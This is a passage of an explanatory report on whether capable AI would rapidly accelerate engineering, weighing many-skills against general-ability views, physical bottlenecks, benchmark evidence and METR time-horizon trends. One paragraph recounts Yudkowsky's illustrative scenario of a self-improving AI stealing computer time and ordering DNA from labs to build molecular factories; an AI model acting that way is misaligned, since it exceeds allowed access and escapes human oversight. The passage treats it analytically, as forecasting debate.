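# Does faster AI mean faster engineering? Intelligence as many skills, and the physical limits on rapid gains

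## The claim and how to judge it

Forecasters disagree about how much very capable artificial intelligence (AI) would speed up engineering. Some expect it to produce decades of technological progress in a few years. Others think this cannot happen, because engineering consists of many jobs, each with its own skills, equipment and delays, and smarter software helps with only some of them.

A computer chip is a good test case. Suppose an AI system has an idea for a chip that does the same calculations with half the electricity. Engineers, or the AI itself, must turn the idea into a complete design and check that it works as intended. Somebody must then find a fab (a factory that makes chips) with spare capacity. If every suitable fab is full, the choice is to wait or build another, and the companies that make equipment for new fabs have waiting lists too. When the first samples arrive, technicians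 test them, some fail, and the design has to be revised and tested again. Faster AI shortens some of these steps a great deal, but it is much less clear whether it shortens the wait for a fab.

People who doubt that AI will bring rapid gains tend to generalise from cases like this one. Their argument has three parts:

- (a) Intelligence is many skills. The word is a name for a collection of separate abilities, and developers must improve them one by one.
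- (b) Applied progress needs many kinds of physical resources, such as factories, instruments, materials and experiments.
- (c) Therefore AI cannot bring very rapid gains.

Claim (a) is the many-skills view. The rival general-ability view is that one underlying capacity to learn and reason raises performance on most mental tasks together. A writer at the newsletter Wyclif's Dust doubts that learning the unwritten skills of a good lawyer would make an AI a better doctor, or that a town planner's knowledge of Leeds would be much use in Bristol. On the many-skills view, AI masters fields of expertise one at a time, in a "slow grind", even if its basic cognitive abilities are superhuman.

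The physical-resources claim can be true even if the many-skills view is false. If the general-ability view were entirely right, and a single AI system did every mental job in the chip industry better than the people who do it now, chip factories would still be running at full capacity. The many-skills view can also hold where physical resources aren't a limit, since mathematical skills could be entirely separate from one another and proving a theorem still wouldn't require a factory. Separate skills don't guarantee slow progress either, because a developer could train many of them at the same time and copy the results to every machine it owns.

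### Bottlenecks, substitutes and complements

Even if progress needs many resources, it follows that AI cannot bring very rapid gains only with a further premise about how the tasks in a project combine. A bottleneck is a task or resource that limits the whole project however fast the rest becomes. For example, if a chip factory has a year-long queue, a designer who finishes in a day instead of a month saves almost a month, but the project still takes over a year.

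Whether a scarce resource is a bottleneck depends on what can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. Ege Erdil, a forecaster and co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, gave an example of each in *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Aluminium is an excellent metal for aircraft, but a manufacturer that runs out can use a worse metal and accept higher fuel consumption. An army with only a hundred soldiers can't make up for the shortage with superb leadership.

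The same question arises inside AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data and compute (the hardware and running time used to train, test and run AI systems) as inputs that might run short. Whether a shortage of any one would hold up progress depends on how complementary the inputs are.

In a passage that appears in The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A slow task that engineers can skip is not a bottleneck, and neither is an essential task that AI speeds up along with everything else. A long list of the resources that go into a chip is therefore little evidence of a limit until someone shows that at least one of them is both essential and hard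 to improve.

### Good's argument

The idea that the sceptics oppose goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

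The many-skills view postpones the first step of this reasoning rather than refuting it. Good's definition assumes a machine that already surpasses people in every intellectual activity. A sceptic can reply that developers will reach that level one skill at a time, with no particular date on which an explosion begins.

The physical-resources claim applies to a later step, manufacture, which unlike design is mostly not intellectual work. This hardly matters if the better machine is a better program, because existing computers can run it at once. But if it is a better chip, Good's argument covers only the design, which must then wait its turn to be made at a fab.

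Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sketched how an AI could improve without waiting for new chip factories in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The AI begins by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers. By the time those gains run out, it can predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which then build faster processors.

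The scenario assumes that physical resources matter but that a clever enough system will find a very short path to them. Whether such a path exists is an empirical question about chemistry, and each protein that doesn't work as intended delays the AI by another three days. Yudkowsky offered the story as one of three illustrations, alongside a "fizzle" in which self-improvement peters out, and warned that every such story adds many assumptions.

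### Vinding's two senses of "intelligence"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". The writer Magnus Vinding distinguishes between an individual's cognitive abilities, the kind IQ tests try to measure, and the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Putting up a large building or sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes a lot of the second, and individual cognitive ability supplies only part of it. These projects also need physical equipment, such as a launch pad, which an AI could lack even if it could outthink everyone alive.

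Vinding builds two models of growth on this distinction. In Model 1, human cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technology and the economy. Once AI surpasses people in enough mental abilities, that limit no longer applies, and the economy might double every few months or weeks. In Model 2, cognitive ability is an important limit among many. Mines, instruments, engines and power stations also determine what people can make next. Each generation of tools helps produce the next, so in this model technology has been improving itself gradually for centuries, across the whole network of tools.

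Vinding favours Model 2. He expects growth to stay close to existing trends, and the other limits to persist, even if AI surpasses 100 percent of human cognitive abilities. This version of the physical-resources claim does not depend on the many-skills view.

Vinding's case is mainly historical. Human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, while tools and culture have changed enormously. Computers have been superhuman at calculation since about 1950, yet world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to around 3 percent in the 2010s. He also points to physical limits. Electric motors, pumps and power transmission already run at around 90 percent efficiency, so even a brilliant engineer could gain very little except by building more of them.

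Vinding calls these observations weak evidence individually, and the one about computers is probably weaker than it looks. If people are still essential for the mental tasks that software cannot do, software can be superhuman at arithmetic for seventy years without affecting growth much, and growth could still jump when AI takes over the remaining tasks. Vinding considers a version of this reply in which one set of skills, such as planning or coding, turns out to matter most. He answers that hardware would still be hard to make, partly because of physical limits. His argument therefore depends again on factories and materials, and the history of calculating machines does little to settle the matter.

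### The "horsepower explosion"

Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, similarly told Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase sharply, but agriculture, transport, law and finance were changing at the same time, and people were moving into cities. The acceleration came from all of these together.

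Erdil added the example of the light bulb. The idea is simple: a hot enough object glows. But Thomas Edison spent a long time trying filaments to find one that lasted and gave off enough light. American homes in about 1880 also had no electricity, so power stations and power lines had to be built before anyone could use the bulb.

The comparison is imperfect because horsepower could not draft a contract or plan a railway, whereas intelligence goes into almost everything on Besiroglu's list. A large new supply of intelligence could therefore help many sectors at once, though unevenly, since financing a railway is mostly mental work and laying the track is mostly physical.

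Besiroglu and Erdil accept that bottlenecks exist but reject the conclusion that gains must be slow. They doubt that AI could advance rapidly through software alone, but they expect the economy to grow by 30 percent a year or more once AI can replace workers flexibly, because labour, machinery, data and research would then all expand together. Besiroglu supported this with a rough calculation. An H100, a common AI chip, costs around $30,000 and performs about as many operations per second as some estimates give for the human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within months, which suggests that the economy could double in about a year.

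The arithmetic works if a buyer can always get another chip at roughly the same price, but a large part of the sceptics' question is how fast the world can make more chips.

### Three kinds of rapid gains

People also mean different things when they talk about acceleration. Some mean AI's own abilities, others technology in general or economic output. Yudkowsky insisted that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speed-up. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy that runs software copies of human brains, where output doubles within months though none of the copies is cleverer than a person.

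Some evidence suggests that AI's own abilities are already improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the release in 2024 of models trained to reason at length before answering. The measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where it can't.

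An intelligence explosion would be a much sharper change. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. They take the possibility seriously enough to ask governments to prepare for it, but they also say that AI systems which surpass people generally might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. One can therefore believe that rapid advances in AI are possible and be undecided about whether they would lead to rapid advances in technology.

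In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more confident. They think AI will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. In their simple model, this requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their cautious scenario still exceeds it, with AI research effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the human total.

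They also argue that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance rapidly while particle physics makes no progress. And with so much thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment very carefully.

These replies have force, particularly the last. But the extra factor of about ten that allows for physical limits is an assumption. If thinking and laboratory equipment are strong enough complements, no amount of extra thinking will make up for missing equipment. The appeal to averages is also weaker for engineering than for science as a whole, because a theorem can't replace a chip that nobody has had time to make.

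Economic output would probably come last. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect rapid physical expansion to start after an intelligence explosion and proceed more slowly. Experience up to mid-2026 fits that order. The economist Noah Smith noted in the newsletter Noahpinion that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, while productivity growth was decent but unremarkable and there were slightly more long-distance truckers than ten years before.

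This shows that AI's abilities can improve sharply without an immediate rise in output, but not how long the lag will last. Smith discusses two different explanations for the lag. One is bottlenecks, such as slow governance. The other is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Past a certain point, for example, a smarter election forecaster gains almost nothing because so much of the outcome is chance. This second explanation would be a reason to expect slow gains even if intelligence were a single ability and factories were plentiful.

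### The order of the questions

Erdil told Patel that, to be convincing, an argument from bottlenecks should name the tasks that AI will fail to speed up, give their share of the economy, and estimate how much they will hold back everything else. The estimate should also allow for people who leave automated jobs to work on the slow tasks. This demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that the bottlenecks will be overcome.

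This report begins with whether mental ability is one thing or many, because the answer affects how many tasks a single advance in AI can reach. It then lists the tasks and resources that go into an engineering advance. Chip design, factories and their equipment, hands-on skill, and physical experiments need separate estimates, because AI may speed up one of them enormously and another hardly at all. Those estimates are then used to calculate a speed-up for a whole project. The report ends with two ways AI might escape the limits altogether: improving itself through software alone, or building the factories and laboratories it lacks.

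## Whether mental ability is one thing or many skills

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began a long public debate about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, quotes him describing a system that becomes far smarter than anything around it within weeks or hours, then delivers technology that would otherwise take people decades to develop. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the whole economy grow much faster, but he doubted that one small project could outrun everyone else. Much of their disagreement came from different ideas of what intelligence is.

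### Hanson's modules and Drexler's pool of resources

Hanson gave his reasons most directly in 2014, after reading *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Hanson's view, "intelligence" just means the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them. People do these tasks with a brain full of specialised parts, or modules, which evolution refined over a very long time. Programmers similarly combine software modules from libraries they have slowly built up over seventy years. Since intelligence is a name for having many good modules, Hanson wrote, "there's no one place to improve it". A system that performs well on a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so a system that is much better than everyone else's needs thousands of better ones. Hanson thought this was more innovation than any single project could produce, even one as large as the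 effort to build the atomic bomb.

He compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, will be powerful and involves iron and coal. Such a person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square. Industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

The argument requires both that the mind has many modules and that each needs separate work. If one method could improve thousands of modules together, the mind could still improve quickly. Hanson thought no such method exists, partly because in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a system's overall design matter much compared with getting a lot of detail right.

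Hanson's conclusion was also narrower than the sceptical claim about engineering. It concerned only whether one project could race ahead of the world, so anyone who uses his modules to argue against rapid progress in general goes further than he did.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view by looking at how developers build and use AI. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes AI as a pool of resources. One system solves geometry problems and another designs proteins. Developers can combine a vision model with a language model or a vehicle controller, and they can run millions of copies of each.

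Drexler points out that the word "intelligent" covers two properties, the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks. People call a child intelligent because of what the child can learn, and an adult because of what the adult can do. An adult with a certain kind of amnesia may keep a lifetime's expertise but be unable to learn anything new. In AI, learning and doing usually happen at separate times, because developers train a model, test it and then deploy it.

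The many-skills view could be right about doing, since a good circuit designer and a good lawyer know different things, even if a single way of learning produces both. Drexler's pool doesn't imply slow progress. He describes AI research itself as a set of tasks and observes that AI is doing more and more of them.

### The case for a general ability

Yudkowsky defined general intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains, or the ability to find good ways of reaching goals in many fields. His favourite evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times larger, but he thought better algorithms explained most of the difference in ability. Humans can do physics, chemistry and programming even though evolution never selected our ancestors for them, which is hard to explain if each field needs its own mental module.

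A defender of modules can reply that each module does a small piece of work rather than a whole job, just as knives, pans and an oven each serve for many dishes. This is a good reply, but it concedes that a single improvement could reach many fields if they share most of their modules, as a better oven improves every baked dish.

Evidence from the brain is mixed. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory essay, contrasts a "compact" intelligence, which uses one efficient method for everything, with an "ensemble" of many narrow methods. Damage to one part of the visual system can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and very rarely the reverse happens. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, and by nine months they have become better with human faces. Both findings are signs of specialisation, but in people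 born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision can take on reading braille or hearing words, which suggests that the same tissue can learn quite different skills.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the general-ability view in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence with physical strength. He argued that "strength" is a useful word because people with strong arms tend to have strong legs, and someone who wins at wrestling will probably lift more too. Nobody has to believe that strength is a mysterious essence to use the word this way. Mental abilities also tend to go together. Verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76.

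Alexander's other argument comes from the history of AI. For decades, researchers tried to build expertise into their programs by hand, with linguists working on language and neuroscientists on vision. Systems that instead learned from more data, with more computing power, did better. Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern the Bitter Lesson.

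This record is strong evidence against Hanson's picture of how software improves. He thought well of Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, while Yudkowsky expected it to fail. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc.

But the Bitter Lesson is about how systems learn. One method can learn almost anything and still need separate data for each thing it learns. Yudkowsky and Hanson had this argument again in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person by playing only against itself. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists, and that adding one more did not produce a system with the scope of the world economy.

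### Why correlated scores settle little

Alexander's correlations fit the general-ability view, but they would also appear if no general ability existed. Suppose a mind has 100 modules whose quality varies independently. Each test draws on 50 of them, chosen at random, and the score is the sum of their qualities. Any two tests will then share about 25 modules. Only the shared modules make the two scores rise and fall together, but all 50 contribute to the variation in each score, so the correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. People who do well on one test will tend to do well on the others, and a psychologist could easily mistake this for a single underlying talent.

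The correlation rises with more overlap. If each test draws on 72 of the 100 modules, two tests share about 52, and their scores correlate at 0.72, which happens to match the SAT figure. Hanson made the same point in passing in 2014.

Ranking minds on a single scale is also problematic. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score depends on which tasks the tester includes and how much weight each one gets, and that equally reasonable weightings can give very different scores. They accept that some systems are more general than others, but they think generality means success at many goals in many environments, and that no single number captures it. They expect AI to be "strange", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy.

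Training a system on only one skill and measuring whether its others improve would be more informative than a correlation. On the compact view, the other skills should improve. On the ensemble view, the system would have to learn each field separately. The 100-module mind falls in between. If practice for one test improves all 50 of the modules behind it, every other test score rises by about half as much, because half of the modules behind that score have improved. So the experiment cannot distinguish a true general ability from a large overlap between modules. But for judging how far one advance in AI would spread through engineering, it matters how much the other skills improve, whatever the cause.

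### One dimension in the benchmark scores

AI models' scores show the same kind of correlation as people's. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Researchers often study them with factor analysis, a statistical method for estimating how few underlying quantities could explain how the scores vary together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a smaller sample of 19 models and five benchmarks, and reports that the leading component accounted for 90 percent of the variation and the next for 7 percent.

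The number of factors is less settled. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies that disagree. One study, of 29 models, found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The other found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Even in the three-factor study, comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling.

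Epoch AI combines about forty benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which predicts results on the individual benchmarks well. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found that one component captured about half the variation in the data. A few dozen tests of the 100-module mind would give almost the same result, so this finding is not strong evidence for a general ability. If every pair of those tests has a correlation of 0.5, the leading component accounts for slightly over half the variation. Reaching the 75 percent figure would require more overlap, with each benchmark drawing on roughly three-quarters of the modules.

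Correlations between benchmarks also tend to be larger when the models compared were released over a longer period. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with spelling ability because older children have bigger feet and spell better. Similarly, newer AI models do better on almost everything because they have more computing power, more data and more specialised training than older ones. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warned that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, correlated at 0.79, and benchmarks in different categories at 0.68. This small drop mildly supports the general-ability view.

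Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds that would produce these numbers. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the scores, and a developer who improves it raises them all. In a "contingent" world, developers work on each ability separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. The analysis also found a second, much weaker component, which separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were good at operating software over many steps and less good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this had not automatically led to top results in mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

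About a year later, that evidence looks weaker, or at least harder to interpret. Claude models did not stay behind in mathematics, and in November 2026 one of them helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may have trained them much harder on mathematics, or broader improvements may have been enough, but we can't tell which from benchmark scores.

### Training one skill and testing others

Mathematics is the obvious subject for a transfer experiment because developers have plenty of problems with answers that a computer can check. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) cites research suggesting that learning mathematics strengthens people's general reasoning, and tests whether the same holds for language models. But *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models with better mathematical reasoning and found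 that only some had also improved in other areas.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely in future. They then tested both models on mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and more general tasks.

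Gemma and Qwen both improved at mathematics. Although they were trained on the same data, on many other tests one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training data improved its coding but not all its other skills. Training the models to imitate worked solutions gave worse results. Gemma got worse at every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and got worse on many others.

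Cheng and colleagues compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training mostly made the model favour some strategies over others, although about 13 percent of the answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier answers to the same question.

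Their explanation is that a preference for a strategy spreads to other problems that the model represents similarly. This improves performance when the favoured strategy works on those problems, but harms it when they need a strategy that training has made rare. A student who has spent a year on algebra may do better at physics and worse at puzzles that need trial and error.

Sometimes the benefit was large. Mathematics training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt success rate on BoxNet puzzles from 3.8 to 9.9 percent. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, the share it solved rose from 34 to 51 percent.

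This pattern fits neither of the simple views. If skills were entirely separate, training in mathematics would not affect the others, and if they were all one ability, everything would improve. The experiment was small by current standards, with only 200 training steps and two models far smaller than the leading ones, so larger models may well share more between skills. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an AI that gets much better at one kind of engineering calculation will get better at another without further training.

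The best example of a broad gain is the first stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. As Epoch AI notes, models trained this way quickly beat specialised programs at many language tasks. But text from the internet contains something about nearly every subject, so the models may have learned thousands of skills at once rather than one skill that covers them all. The distinction may not matter to a developer when the data exist, but it does in fields where hardly anyone has written down the relevant knowledge, because the developer then has to collect new data.

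### How far behind can a skill be?

Another way to compare an AI's skills is to measure the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of METR's own tasks involve software. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in several other fields.

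| Field | Time horizon in early to mid-2025 | Rate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |

Programming and using a graphical interface look like separate skills, since a model that can work for an hour on a program might fail after a minute of clicking through menus. Part of the gap seems to have come from something as small as inaccurate mouse clicks, which reportedly caused 75 percent of the failures examined in one computer-use benchmark. If that is right, one weak component was enough to hold back a whole category of computer tasks.

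A large gap in level can still close quickly if AI is improving fast enough at the skill. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings. If horizons double every four months, a skill that is a hundred times behind reaches the leaders' present level in a little over two years. At self-driving's rate of one doubling every 20 months, that would take about eleven years. For engineering, then, how fast AI is improving at a task matters more than how bad it is at the task today.

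The evidence is thinnest there. METR had very few fields with short horizons to study, and its sample left out most of what managers and nurses do. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to score, which makes it easier to train on. The similar growth rates may partly reflect what researchers choose to measure.

Software horizons now double about every 3.6 months, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

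The trend seems fairly reliable, but the exact numbers are less so. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30 minutes. So progress from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

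AI's performance on tests also differs from its performance in ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a model with a new employee or an outside contractor, who lacks an experienced colleague's background, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over a professional's working day. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than the benchmarks suggest. At a success rate of 80 percent, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the gap will not close by itself in a couple of years, and AI's progress in real work will be more like its progress in self-driving than in programming contests.

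### Proofs and judgement

The unevenness is most striking in mathematics. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The newsletter post *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

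According to the same post, AI is still remarkably bad at writing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a weakness closer to engineering when it asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

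A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would presumably be a decent judge of an argument, so this pattern is hard to explain on a strong general-ability view. It is an example of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. They also warn against reading too much into failures at apparently easy tasks, since people have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence.

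The most likely explanation is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and in mathematics and programming a computer can supply it millions of times. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. This explanation divides work by how easily someone can check the result, whereas Hanson drew the line between modules. A single profession can include both kinds of work. Engineers do calculations, and a simulation can show within minutes whether a design meets its specification. They also decide which product to develop, or which of twenty possible faults to investigate first, and only the outcome shows whether that decision was right.

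So the many-skills view still holds in a modified form. One learning method works for a great many skills, so developers don't have to build each one by hand, as Hanson supposed they would. But they do seem to need suitable data and a way to check success for each kind of work, and progress is slower where these are missing. Each new skill therefore takes a lot of work, though developers can train many at once. Manual skills need separate treatment.

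### How the forecasts have done

Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Three years later he still thought it might take that long, because progress averaged over all fields had been slow. He was badly wrong about programming and mathematics. His forecast could still be right about the full range of human abilities, but only if progress on the remaining ones almost stopped. He erred by projecting forward the slow growth of hand-made software from before the method of making software changed.

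He did better on other questions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the debate's predictions and puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc and right to expect AI before software copies of human brains. But he thought algorithms mattered far more than hardware, and once guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. In fact, progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power.

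Hanson also expected AI designs to converge on a standard, so that projects could easily build on each other's improvements, while Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay inside the project that made them. Hanson was right about this too. Most leading systems now use variants of one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech, images and language together. This shared design is a good reason to think no single project will leave all the others behind. It also undermines Hanson's claim that there is no one place to improve intelligence, since the transformer is fairly close to being such a place.

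Besiroglu and Erdil made a more careful version of the many-skills forecast in their 2025 interview with Patel. They counted about one major new AI ability every three years over the previous decade: playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. They thought AI might still need several more before it could do any job a person can do remotely, and suggested coherence over very long tasks, acting independently and fully understanding images and sound.

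Three more abilities at three years each would take until about 2034. Erdil's estimate for full automation of remote work was around 2045, and Besiroglu's was perhaps five years earlier. One reason for the later dates was the limit on computing power. Developers had increased training compute by a factor of a billion or more in about ten years, and Besiroglu thought there was room for only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase before training consumed a sizeable share of world output. If each new ability requires a thousandfold increase, as the past decade suggested, that leaves room for about one more.

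Progress on long tasks has been faster than this. The length of task that AI can complete half the time, as measured by METR, rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in the twenty months to November 2026, without another thousandfold increase in training compute. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028. This is only an extrapolation, and it applies to tasks with checkable answers, but it makes "one major ability every three years" seem too slow for software work.

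But Erdil and Besiroglu set a broader standard. Erdil warned against treating a job as a single task, since a travel agent does much more than book flights. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a new game that nobody had discussed online and play it to the end, because that would require long-term planning, vision and reasoning together. Software benchmarks don't test this combination.

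Their date is also for an AI that can do everything a remote worker does, so it depends on the last skill AI acquires. A forecast based on the fastest skills will be too early. But engineers could gain a great deal from AI long before 2045 if the skills it acquires late are a small part of their work, or if people can keep doing the work that needs them.

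## Breaking an engineering advance into tasks and resources

If AI acquires some skills late, the effect on a project depends on how much of the project needs those skills. Finding out requires breaking the project down in detail, and project managers have a standard way to do this. They list every task between the idea and the working product, how long each takes, and which other tasks must finish before it can start. The chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest in total is called the critical path, and it sets the finishing date.

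To judge the effect of AI, we also need to ask what limits each task. The limit is usually one of seven things: thought, computing time, data, skilled manual work, equipment and materials, permission, or time that has to pass. One way to check whether thought is the limit is to ask whether the task would finish much sooner if a thousand brilliant engineers joined the project without bringing any tools.

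Sorting tasks this way can reveal unexpected limits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks and lists the steps in an economics project that uses confidential US government records. The researcher gets approval from the Census Bureau, finds a secure data centre nearby, learns how the databases work, writes and runs the analysis, and completes a disclosure process. Almost all of this is desk work, but the researcher needs permission at the start and again at the end.

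### A five-task example

Suppose a company is developing a new water pump.

| Task | Weeks | Can start after | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the pump | 6 | – | Thought |
| Write the control software | 8 | Design | Thought |
| Get a metal housing made | 14 | Design | Equipment and materials |
| Assemble a prototype | 2 | Software and housing | Skilled hands |
| Run an endurance test | 10 | Assembly | Time that has to pass |

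The 14 weeks for the housing are a lead time, the wait between ordering something and receiving it. The critical path runs through design, housing, assembly and test, and takes 32 weeks. Programmers write the software during the wait for the housing, so an AI that writes it in a day does not shorten the project. The project would finish five weeks sooner if an AI cut the design from six weeks to one.

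If the company keeps the original plan but finds a supplier who can deliver the housing in 4 weeks instead of 14, the project gets only 6 weeks shorter, because the software now takes longer than the housing and is on the critical path. Using the AI programmer would then save another 4 weeks, bringing the total down to 22.

AI can also shorten a project without shortening any single task, by reducing how often steps have to be repeated. Suppose half of all prototypes fail the endurance test, and each failure adds 26 weeks for a new housing, assembly and test. On average the company needs two rounds, and the original project takes 58 weeks. If better design work raises the pass rate to 90 percent, the average falls to about 35 weeks.

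Arguments about AI and drug development can come from confusing a drug's chance of success with the time its trial takes. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026) makes this distinction in response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Only about 10 percent of drugs that enter trials succeed, and AI may improve on that, but recruiting 1,000 patients at ten sites takes time however good the drug is. This is mostly right, but the two are not fully independent, because a drug with a large, obvious effect needs fewer patients to prove that it works.

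### Two lists of limits, two forecasts

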